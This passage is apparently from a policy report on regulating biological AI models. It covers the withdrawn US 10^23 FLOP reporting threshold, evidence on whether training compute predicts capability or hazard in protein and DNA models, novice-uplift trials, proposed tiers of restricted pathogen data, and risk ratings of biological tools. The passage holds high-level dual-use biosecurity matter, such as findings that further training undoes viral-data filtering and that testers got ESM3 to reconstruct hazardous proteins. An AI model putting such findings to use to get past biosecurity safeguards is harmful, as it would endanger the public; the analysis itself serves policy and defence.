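Commerce first sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would require developers to notify the department every quarter of any relevant training run under way or planned for the next six months, and to answer its follow-up questions within 30 days.

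The text of the proposed rule contains only the general threshold of 10^26 operations. In the accompanying discussion, Commerce said it would address models trained primarily on biological sequence data, at the lower threshold of 10^23, in "a separate survey". It did not say when it would send out the survey or what questions it would include.

Commerce did not explain the separation. It probably made the rule easier to justify under the law on small businesses. The department certified that the rule would have no significant effect on small organisations, because only companies with vast computing power could reach the thresholds. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies reached them at the time, all of them well resourced. A training run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000 at the price Heim and Koessler used, so Commerce would have found it much harder to certify the same for biological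 models.

The proposed rule would also have clarified whether universities had to report, because it defined a company broadly enough to include academic institutions and research centres. Section 4.2 of the order requires "companies" to report models, but its duty to report computing clusters also covers individuals and other organisations. This difference left some doubt about universities, whose laboratories train many of the largest models in the field.

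Commerce never finished the process. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed both the instruction to collect the reports and the two interim thresholds. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The Defense Production Act generally keeps answers to such surveys confidential, so the public would probably not learn whether any developer of a biological model had filed a report.

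### Later American laws and bills

Five U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in December 2024. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review advanced models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks before their release. It would have covered models that were accessible to users in the United States, were trained with more than 10^26 operations, and were either general-purpose or "designed to produce outputs" relating to one of several hazardous fields, including biology.

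The bill would have covered specialised biological models, but unlike the executive order, it set the same compute threshold for them as for general-purpose models. xTrimoPGLM-100B would have needed more than 160 times as much training compute to reach it. The bill required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend any changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do, so a lower threshold for biological models might have come later. AGORA lists the bill as defunct.

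The main state laws do not restore the lower threshold either. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a foundation model partly by the generality of its output, so a pure protein model would probably fall outside it at any size. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 and has no separate threshold for biology.

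In Congress, the focus shifted in 2026 towards company size. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) in June. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, the draft would require large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish risk frameworks and reports. The two later introduced a bill based on one part of the draft, covering independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A revenue test exempts university laboratories and young biotechnology companies whatever they train, which is nearly the opposite effect of a low compute threshold for biological models.

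Another federal bill, the *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act*, would direct NIST to develop standards that make certain biological datasets ready for use in AI models. The bill is meant to make biological data more useful for training, whereas the executive order required developers to report large amounts of training on such data.

### What the biological threshold had to assume

A lower threshold makes sense only if biological models can be dangerous at a scale where general-purpose models are not. Comments to the government gave some support for this, but also suggested that 10^23 might be the wrong threshold. Encode Justice argued that narrow biological models well below the threshold could be as risky as a general-purpose model above 10^26. It cited a news story about a model that proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons. The story suggests that a specialised model can be hazardous, but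 it concerns chemistry, for which the order set no lower threshold.

The threshold also relied on compute to separate more hazardous biological models from less hazardous ones. Whether compute can do this depends on how these models scale, which requires evidence. Writing on behalf of SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity research organisation, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) suggested in *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities* that standards for biological design tools could include capability thresholds that differ by type of model. A tool that predicts protein structures and a tool that predicts the properties of a pathogen might then face different requirements even if they used the same amount of compute.

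The low threshold put almost no burden on American laboratories at first, because only one model exceeded it in early 2024 and that model was Chinese. The burden would have grown with the field. Commerce estimated that its general rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies that had to report, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 of them. That is trivial for a leading AI company, but it is around 6% of the working time of a three-person laboratory. However, a survey for biological models could have been much shorter, and Commerce could have raised the threshold as more laboratories reached it.

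Finally, the reports had to be useful to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office in charge of the proposed rule, said the information would be vital for limiting the risk that foreign adversaries and non-state actors would misuse AI models. This argument is more convincing for a company that keeps its weights secret than for most developers of biological models. Epoch AI found that the vast majority of the models in its dataset were free to download, so there was little point in asking how their developers protected the weights.

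For openly released models, a report would be most valuable before release, when the government could still ask for tests or persuade the developer to hold the weights back. A company plans a run of 10^26 FLOP many months ahead, but a laboratory with access to a thousand chips can decide on a run of 10^23 FLOP and finish it within two weeks. With quarterly notifications like those in the general proposal, a laboratory that planned a run after filing one report could train the model and publish its weights before the next report was due.

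## Does training compute predict hazard in biological models?

The American threshold for biological models was based on the assumption that training compute predicts capability and that capability predicts hazard. Researchers have tested fairly often whether compute predicts capability, at least for proteins, but there is much less evidence on whether capability predicts hazard.

### How much compute the leading models used

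ESM3 probably had the largest training run of any biological model when it appeared. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, said it believed so in its launch announcement, *ESM3*. The company's preprint, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), puts the model's training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, almost eleven times the American threshold.

The figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP is for the largest version of ESM3, which has 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale released only the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, for anyone to download. Which version the figure describes can be checked by estimating training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For the largest version, the figure implies about 1.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 2.4 passes through the 771 billion unique tokens in the training data. The smallest version would have needed about 127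 trillion tokens, or 165 passes, to use the same compute. If it processed as many tokens as the largest did, its training took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the threshold.

Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters, according to a 2026 Epoch AI report that does not give the model's total compute. By the same shortcut, a model of that size passes 10^23 FLOP after about 420 billion tokens. That is little more than half the number of unique tokens in ESM3's data, so Evo 2 probably exceeded the threshold. The shortcut is rough here because the original Evo combined transformer layers with another type of layer.

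Tools that predict protein structures, as AlphaFold 2 does, can need far less training compute. RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source tool for the same task, has 130 million parameters and was trained for four weeks on eight V100 chips. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) estimated that the training used at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP and would have cost about $10,000.

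| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Relation to 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | About 11 times above |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | About 6 × 10^23 FLOP | About 6 times above |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | Above 10^23 FLOP if it processed more than 420 billion tokens | Probably above |
| ESM3, open version | 1.4 billion | About 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP if it processed as many tokens as the largest | Probably below |
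| RoseTTAFold | 130 million | At most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP | At least 270 times below |

The largest biological training runs do not seem to have grown much since ESM3. Epoch AI found compute figures for only a small subset of recent models, and these range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. If the earlier ninefold annual growth had continued, the largest models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by early 2026. *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) had already found that growth was rapid from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed. However, these surveys rely mostly on published papers, and Epoch AI has little information about models that drug companies develop for their own use.

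Heim and Koessler cite a hundredfold gap in training compute between biological tools and general-purpose models, which matches Epoch AI's comparison of the largest training runs of each kind. But the gap is much larger for a tool like RoseTTAFold, which used about 27,000 times less compute than a general-purpose model at the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

Epoch AI's database gives some idea of how many laboratories a threshold for such tools would cover, which Heim and Koessler do not specify. It contains 1,196 biological models released since September 2024, most of them from universities. Of the 865 models with information about the developers' organisations, 29% came from international collaborations, so a single government would often have authority over only part of a team.

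How many of these developers could reach 10^23 FLOP depends on the cost of the training run. The earlier estimate of $70,000 may be too low. Epoch AI puts a run of 10^24 FLOP in the "high millions of dollars", which implies closer to $1 million for 10^23. An ordinary university laboratory might cover $70,000 with a grant, but at around $1 million the threshold would mostly affect companies and large institutes.

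### Where more compute helps

A compute threshold has some basis if biological models follow scaling laws as language models do. *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025), a review published with a National Academies report, includes improvement with scale in its definition of a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.

The best example is ESM3, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, structure and function. A figure from the ESM3 paper, which the science news site Astrobiology reproduced in 2025, compares the model's three versions on proteins kept out of training. Their predictions improve as training compute increases.

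Larger versions of ESM3 were better at predicting hidden amino acids, which would matter little to a regulator on its own, but they were also better at design. In one test, the model had to design a protein in which amino acids far apart in the sequence come together at specified positions in space. According to EvolutionaryScale, larger versions solved harder problems of this kind, and their advantage became clearer after further training on feedback about the model's own designs. The company sells access to its models, so it has an interest in showing that scale improves performance, and three sizes are too few to establish a trend with much confidence.

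Independent researchers have found similar gains on tasks involving protein structure. *Integration of pre-trained protein language models into geometric deep learning networks* (2023) fed information from ESM-2, the predecessor of ESM3, into networks that analyse three-dimensional shapes. The combined systems improved as ESM-2 grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

### Where larger models stop improving

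Another important ability is predicting how a mutation affects a protein. Researchers use these predictions to interpret genetic diseases, design drugs and follow the evolution of viruses, but they might also help someone alter a pathogen. In 2023, *Genome-wide prediction of disease variant effects with a deep protein language model* still forecast further improvement from larger models, though it noted that the benefits of scale were not always straightforward.

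Later tests have mostly contradicted that expectation. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of ESM-2, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, on 154 sets of laboratory measurements, each recording how well a protein works after many different mutations. The version with 650 million parameters predicted the measurements better overall than the versions with 3 billion and 15 billion. The largest version used about 23 times as much training compute as the 650-million version, assuming both processed the same amount of data.

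Hou and colleagues examined one well-studied human protein, PTEN. They measured performance by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model orders the mutations exactly as the experiment does and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The version with 150 million parameters reached 0.55 for effects on cell growth and 0.46 for effects on the protein's stability. The smallest and largest versions scored below 0.3 on both measures.

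The reason lies in how researchers get a prediction out of these models. ESM-2 learned which amino acids are likely at each position in a protein, and nobody trained it on the effects of mutations. Researchers therefore use the difference

score = log p(mutant) − log p(original),

where p is the probability that the model gives to a sequence. A score near zero means that the mutation is probably harmless, and a strongly negative score means that it probably damages the protein. A very small model finds most amino acids about equally plausible, so nearly every score is close to zero. A very large model can become so confident in the natural sequence that almost every mutation looks damaging. Predictions were best in between, when the model gave the natural amino acids a probability of roughly 0.3.

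This explanation makes the plateau less reassuring. Within the best range of probabilities, all sizes of ESM-2 performed about equally well, so the larger versions had not lost the relevant knowledge. Hou and colleagues also found that models were better at judging different substitutions at the same position when they were more confident, although even the best models were poor at this. If someone finds a scoring method that gets more out of large models, performance might rise with compute again.

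The plateau also appears when researchers train a second, simpler model on ESM-2's internal representations. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* (2025) reports that medium-sized models did well in this use too. Another explanation for the limited gains, according to the paper, is that ESM-2's developers enlarged the model without enlarging the dataset to match. If so, the problem is a shortage of suitable data, and compute would become more informative once developers had more such data.

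Other comparisons support a peak at a moderate size:

- *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* (2025) tested models from the ESM family on 94 human proteins and found that performance peaked at 650 million parameters.
- *VenusMutHub* (2025) compared 23 models on 905 smaller datasets. The 650-million version of ESM-2 was the best model that used only sequences, with a correlation of about 0.29 on the larger datasets, but the best model that also used structural information reached about 0.36.
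- *ProGen2* (2022) found a peak at 764 million parameters in a different family of models. Larger versions seemed to do better on proteins far from any natural sequence, though the evidence was only suggestive.

The ProGen2 exception could matter for hazard. Predicting the effect of one change to a familiar protein is a different problem from designing a protein unlike any in nature, and large models may have the advantage at design. That would also fit ESM3's results on difficult design tasks.

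Very small models can sometimes outperform the largest ones. Researchers train a separate EVE model for each protein, using only related proteins from other organisms. Hou and colleagues looked at the tenth of positions where each model's confidence in the natural amino acid was highest. On average, 12.8 of the 19 possible substitutions at these positions were damaging for EVE, compared with 9.0 for the largest ESM-2 model, so EVE was better at finding positions where substitutions do damage. Ranking these two models by training compute would put them in the wrong order for that task.

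More training data does not reliably improve performance either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) tested 14 versions of the protein model AMPLIFY on 213 datasets of mutation effects. Each version was trained on a protein database as it stood in a different year from 2011 to 2024. Performance fell between the 2018 and 2021 versions even though the database had gained about a billion sequences. The best year's average correlation with the measured effects was 0.38.

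Spinner and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models could learn more from sequences. They describe the overall result as a lack of saturation because performance still depends heavily on which sequences the database contains. For β-lactamase, a well-studied bacterial protein, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 over the years.

Experimental measurements made a larger difference. When the researchers also trained a simple model on 10% of the laboratory results for each protein, the average correlation rose to 0.52, and with 80% it rose to around 0.675. These figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because the training and test data could include different mutations at the same position. When the researchers used different positions for training and testing, more laboratory data still improved predictions, but later versions of AMPLIFY didn't do so consistently.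 A small set of relevant measurements can therefore improve some predictions more than years of additional sequences can, and collecting it doesn't require a large training run.

The same difficulty arises with language models. Spinner and colleagues cite an analysis of 46 language-model tasks in which performance scaled predictably on only 39%. But general-purpose models have so many abilities that a regulator can expect some of the dangerous ones to improve with compute even if others do not. A specialised model has fewer abilities, so it matters more whether the one that worries the regulator improves with compute.

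All of these tests concern proteins, so the results for ESM-2 don't measure how DNA models scale. Genome models such as Evo 2 learn from much longer sequences that also include the regions controlling when genes are active. Their performance on predicting mutations might therefore level off at a different size or not at all.

Epoch AI chose not to emphasise compute in its 2026 report on biology because it thinks data availability and quality limit progress more. It also thinks compute might be even less relevant to the capabilities involved in misuse. This judgement does not come from a separate experiment, but it fits the evidence on mutations well.

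### Models built from other models

Developers often start with a model that someone else trained. In Epoch AI's database, 253 of the 1,196 models, or about one in five, are fine-tuned versions of existing models. The protein model ESM-2 is the most common base, with 58 fine-tuned versions, followed by ProtBERT, another protein model, with 15.

These counts are approximate. Epoch AI's researchers used language models to select relevant papers from roughly 34,000 candidates and extract the details. They reviewed 72 notable models individually and checked every reported safeguard, but relied on the language models for most other entries. A paper that mentions its base model only in passing could easily be put in the wrong group.

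*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025) notes that fine-tuning needs far less compute than training a large model from scratch. For the fine-tuned models, which make up about a fifth of the database, the compute that the latest developer used is a poor guide to what the model can do, because most of its ability may come from the earlier training.

Counting the compute used to train a base model would cover the models built on it, but could require too many reports. If ESM-2 had used 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a rule that counted only a developer's own compute would probably miss all 58 models built on it. A rule that also counted ESM-2's training compute would require 58 reports, most of them about small changes to a model the government already knew about. ESM-2 is actually probably below the threshold, since Epoch AI's 2024 survey found only xTrimoPGLM-100B above it, but models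 built on Evo 2 would raise the same problem.

A rule could avoid most of the duplication by requiring a full report on the original model and a short notice from anyone who adapts it using data about pathogens. The type of data would then determine who had to send the notice, and compute would matter only for the original model.

Some systems use a biological model without training anything. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes how agents, which are assistants built on language models, can carry out an analysis from a plain-language request and increasingly use biological models as tools. Connecting an agent to ESM3 does not increase the training compute of either, but it could let people without programming skills use ESM3.

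### The dispute over hazard

Even if compute predicted capability perfectly, lawmakers would still need to know whether more capable biological models make attacks more likely or more severe. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Halstead, 2024), a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, focuses mainly on severity. Chatbots might help novices do what experts can already do, whereas some biological tools might help experts do something new, such as design a pathogen that spreads more easily or kills more people than any known one. In the rule described earlier, biological tools could increase H even if they barely changed p.

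Halstead thinks that most biological tools pose limited risks and that novices are unlikely to use them successfully. Using them takes scientific knowledge and programming skill, although a general-purpose system might eventually supply both. Moulange and colleagues similarly expect misuse to come first from well-resourced groups with technical skills, such as state weapons programmes or people in existing research facilities.

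Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published evidence and were much less worried about the models available at the time. They knew of no case in which anyone had used a biological tool to cause real harm. They pointed out that a design on a computer is only an early step, because an attacker would still have to make, test and release the organism, and each of these steps needs skills, equipment and materials that the software does not provide.

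Peppin and colleagues also questioned how well the tools work. Several studies had found that structures predicted by AlphaFold were less useful than structures determined by experiment for working out how a drug binds to a protein. Data on dangerous organisms can be scarce, expensive or private, so they expected biological tools to improve unevenly. Some of them worked for Cohere and Mistral, which develop AI models and could face regulation, while others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation.

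ESM3 provides some evidence against the view that biological tools perform poorly. EvolutionaryScale used it to design new versions of a fluorescent protein found in jellyfish, then made and tested 96 of the designs. One glowed despite being very different from any natural protein, though it was 50 times dimmer than the natural versions. Starting from that design, the researchers tested another 96 and found one about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins, with 96 of its 229 amino acids different from the closest natural relative. But a skilled team still had to make and measure nearly 200 proteins, which supports Peppin and colleagues' point about laboratory work. A glowing protein is also a much simpler goal than a working pathogen.

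Much of the disagreement is about what to infer from the lack of evidence. Peppin and colleagues think that extraordinary claims need strong evidence and that the published studies do not provide it. Halstead also noted that there were no published assessments of the risk from biological tools, but he expected much of this work to stay secret. Biological tools are also harder to test than chatbots. An evaluator can check whether a chatbot gives away dangerous information that experts already have, but checking whether a biological tool can design a worse virus might mean creating one. Published demonstrations of danger would therefore probably be rare even if the tools were dangerous, so their absence is weak evidence of safety. It isn't evidence of danger either, and the practical obstacles to an attack are well documented.

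They also weigh the number of possible attackers differently. Peppin and colleagues see the need for expertise as reducing the risk, because it leaves fewer people to monitor. This reasoning works well if the severity of attacks stays the same. But if a tool made the worst possible attack much more severe, the danger from a single capable group might outweigh the benefit of having fewer attackers.

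Neither side gives much support to a low compute threshold. Halstead thinks compute probably separates dangerous from harmless biological tools less reliably than it does for language models, because biological tools are so varied. Peppin and colleagues object that small models can match larger ones, that developers can easily manipulate a definition based on the share of biological data, and that the tools use too little compute for a threshold to be practical. Yet they recommend paying more attention to models built for biology and less to general-purpose models as a whole. Someone could accept that recommendation and treat biology as a special case without using compute to decide which biological models matter.

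### What a biology-only threshold leaves out

Much of the published testing on AI and biological misuse concerns general-purpose language models, which a threshold for biological models does not cover. Peppin and colleagues reviewed four early studies. The first, with about a dozen students, suggested that chatbots could help people plan an attack, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. Later experiments by the research organisation RAND, with 45 participants, and by OpenAI, with 100, had such a group and found no statistically significant benefit from language models. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but published too little detail for outsiders to judge the result.

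These studies tested planning and access to information, whereas the trial by Active Site, which section 2's forecasters used to update their estimates, tested practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the trial's results for 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off.

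Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a language model.

Only four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

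Other results were somewhat more favourable to the language models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger and statistically significant. When the researchers divided the tasks after the first into 22 smaller steps, the language-model group did better on 21 of them.

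Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, though no benefit is also quite plausible. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial.

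The models gave good step-by-step instructions but often produced incorrect genetic sequences. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This suggests that a lack of practical skill was a serious obstacle, as Peppin and colleagues had argued. The results may also mean that newer models would help more, since they might make fewer sequence errors and users may get better at asking for what they need.

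The trial has limited relevance to specialised biological tools. It tested whether novices using chatbots could carry out known procedures, while Halstead is mainly concerned that specialised tools could help experts design something new. The trial's weak result does not contradict that concern, but it does weaken the case for assuming that any AI model with biological knowledge makes an attack much easier.

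Developers of the leading language models now routinely test for biological risks. Epoch AI found that the developers of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro all reported assessing these risks and testing for dangerous biological capabilities before release. Such assessments are rare for other models. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's database have a documented risk assessment, and leading language models account for 60% of these, leaving about a dozen others.

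This gap is probably the best argument for some reporting by developers of biological models, because governments know least about the risks of these models. However, the executive order called mainly for the results of tests that developers had already run. Most developers of biological models would have had nothing to report, so a reporting duty would have to require some assessment or pay for one.

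### What a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would catch and miss

A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover xTrimoPGLM-100B, the largest version of ESM3 and probably Evo 2. Halstead wrote that the threshold might apply to only one existing model, but his appendix lists three: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. The word "primarily" probably excluded Galactica.

The developers of these large models also tend to be more careful. Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards in fewer than 3% of biological models, but more often in the most capable ones, such as ESM3. Evo 2's developers assessed its risks before release, and both they and EvolutionaryScale removed some pathogen data before training models for open release. Reports from these developers would be fairly easy to obtain and might contain useful test results, but the government would learn little from them about developers who take no precautions.

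Many of the models that a 10^23 FLOP threshold would miss are small by design. The 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, which often beats much larger models at predicting mutations, would have to process about 26 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. That is around 18 times the total length of the distinct protein sequences that Epoch AI counted in public databases in 2024. Developers therefore have no obvious reason to train a model of that size past the threshold.

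The same is probably true of many tools that predict the traits of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads or whether it resists drugs. Epoch AI considers this category particularly relevant to biosecurity, although it is smaller than protein engineering or drug design. At least 38 models in the database used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Most biological models have tens of millions to a few billion parameters, so a tool in this category could be among the most worrying in the database and still take only a small fraction of 10^23 FLOP to train.

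To include RoseTTAFold, regulators would have to lower the threshold further, to about 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP or less. The rule could then cover anyone able to rent eight older chips for a month. It would apply both to a model that designs enzymes to break down plastic and to one that predicts how a virus will spread, and the regulator could not tell them apart by compute.

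## Stricter rules for biological models that do not use compute

A regulator who accepts that training compute is a poor guide to biological hazard can still treat biology more strictly than other fields. Stricter rules could depend on the data a developer trains on, what the finished model can do, who gets to use it, or the DNA that people order with its help. Of these, only a rule about data can take effect before training, as a compute threshold does.

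### Restricting pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) based on what an AI model could be expected to learn from the data. The restricted levels all concern viruses, and the vast majority of biological data would stay at the lowest level, where anyone can use it.

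| Level | Data | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | None |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms) | Managed access, with logs of who uses the data |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
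| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they run their code on the data and can take out only results that have passed a check. The system would also stop them from exporting the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, so data controls can also restrict models.

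Bloomfield and colleagues propose that scientists classify their data before collecting it, following rules from a new Pathogen Data Board. A local or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, the board would handle the more worrying experiments, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to bind privately funded researchers as well as government grantees. They would like Congress to create the board, but suggest that funding agencies could start with their own rules. The proposal would apply only to newly created data, not to existing public databases.

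All of this assumes that a model needs data about viruses to become good at tasks involving viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues point to ESM3, which did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when its developer left viral proteins out of training, and to Evo 2, which did poorly on predictions about human viruses after a similar exclusion. But nobody has trained an otherwise identical Evo 2 with the missing genomes included, so it is hard to tell how much the exclusion weakened it.

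Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, made that comparison with smaller models. The team, many of them from the UK AI Security Institute, used the ESM-2 design to train models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some learned from a full protein database and others from a copy without viral proteins, and every model processed about 315 billion tokens. (Two of the researchers also worked on the BDL proposal.)

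In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect, as in the ESM-2 experiments described earlier. For the largest model, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average rank correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins, but made almost no difference across 186 sets on other proteins. The drop on viral proteins was 0.068 for the model with 650 million parameters, and smaller models showed no statistically significant drop. Another test used the models' internal representations to predict which distant parts of a protein touch each other. Leaving out viral proteins lowered the largest model's score by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 on others.

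Excluding viruses from the training data mattered more for larger models because it removed most of the benefit of scale on viral proteins. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation on these proteins by 0.196 with viruses in the training data, but only by 0.071 without them. On other proteins, the gain was about 0.23 either way. This may partly explain why compute is a poor signal of hazard, since one can infer little from it about a model's abilities with viruses without also knowing what the model was trained on.

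Narrow exclusions had much of the effect of broad ones, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict as little data as possible. For the 650-million-parameter model, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans took out 0.11% of the database. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8%, but damaged viral predictions only about 1.6 times as much.

There are several reasons for caution, however:

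- Maiwald and colleagues could afford only one training run for each combination of model size and dataset, and they tested only one type of model.
- Most of the lost performance involved a single family, the retroviruses, and predictions for some other families barely changed.
- The tests measure how well a model predicts properties of viral proteins, and nobody has established how such scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

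Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, so Maiwald and colleagues conclude that leaving data out is not a robust safeguard by itself. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, also reports that testers got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins despite the exclusions. Both findings suggest that developers achieve little by leaving data out if others can easily obtain it. The BDL proposal tries to close this gap for new datasets. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the effect mostly stayed within those families. A data rule would therefore do little damage to other research, but the board would have to pick the right families in advance.

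The board would also have to be right about which kinds of data matter most. The proposal assigns higher levels to laboratory measurements of what a virus does than to plain sequences, which fits the earlier finding that a small set of measurements improved predictions about proteins more than years of additional sequences did. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that their levels would need revision if models can learn enough that way.

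Restricting data would hinder beneficial research mainly by delaying it, because vaccine developers need much of the same data. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the committees controlling access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide. They propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, and they ask Congress to pay for the secure computing systems, which small laboratories could not afford. Researchers might also benefit, because controls on the most sensitive data would make it less risky to release models openly.

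Compute could still be useful after the data test. A developer who trains on restricted data might have to report the model only above a certain amount of compute, and the results on scale suggest that compute is more informative within that group. The threshold would have to be low, because the largest model in the experiment used about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual approximation, far less than the 10^23 in the American order. Such a rule would at least avoid the order's difficulty with the word "primarily", because it would depend on whether the training data included any restricted material, not on how large a share it made up.

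### Rating what tools can do

A regulator could instead look at the capabilities of finished models. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, took this approach in their 2025 Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools.

In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the assessors found 1,131 tools through literature searches and expert suggestions, and identified 367 that might have state-of-the-art abilities. From these they selected 57 to assess, covering a range of tasks and designs. The tools fall into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogen properties.

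The assessors gave each of the 57 tools one score for capabilities relevant to misuse and another for maturity and availability, then combined the two into an overall rating. The second score makes sense because a powerful prototype that only its developer can run is less of a concern than a polished tool that anyone can download. The assessors also mapped the tools to a chain of steps towards harm. CLTR had already warned, in Smith, Rose and colleagues' *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, that biological tools could help with more than one step in developing a weapon.

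RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* assessed 57 tools and rated 13 of them (23%) Red, the level of highest concern. It rated 15 Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools are open source. The share of Red tools among all biological tools is probably much lower than 23%, because the assessors picked the 57 partly for their advanced and potentially misusable abilities.

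The index is a first pass at finding tools that deserve closer testing. Halstead recommended that governments regularly survey the scientific literature in a similar way, because testing biological tools directly can be very dangerous. However, a literature survey can only find abilities that somebody has published.

A Red rating has no legal effect, but an authority could attach duties to it, such as an independent assessment or limits on access. It could also designate the tool directly, as the European Commission can with general-purpose models. Either step would often come too late, because nobody can recall an open-source tool once people have downloaded it. Ratings also go out of date. Zakaria warns that connecting a biological tool to a general-purpose model that can plan and reason fundamentally changes the tool's risk.

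RAND is building an observatory that would continuously find and assess new tools, with the more detailed results reserved for trusted government users. It also plans a calculator that would estimate a model's risk from the characteristics and release plans its developer enters. Developers could then assess a model before release, when they can still change their plans. However, the estimate would depend on the developer's own answers, and RAND does not intend it to serve as a safety certificate.

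Being rated places very little burden on a laboratory. The burden on research would come from whatever duties followed, and the index is less useful for assessing it, since Zakaria lists cost–benefit analysis among the improvements for future assessments. For the rule given earlier, the index provides regulators with some information about p and H but almost none about B.

Zakaria notes that developers can build many of these tools with modest compute, so compute would not work well as a first filter if models below the threshold escaped assessment. It could still help assessors decide which of the more than a thousand tools to examine first. It seems reasonable to start with unusually large training runs, as long as small models that predict pathogen traits are also assessed early.

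### Managing who can use a model

A developer can set conditions on the use of a model that is both hazardous and useful. A chatbot can refuse a dangerous request, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that biological models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse any request. The review concludes that controls outside the model have to provide most of the protection.

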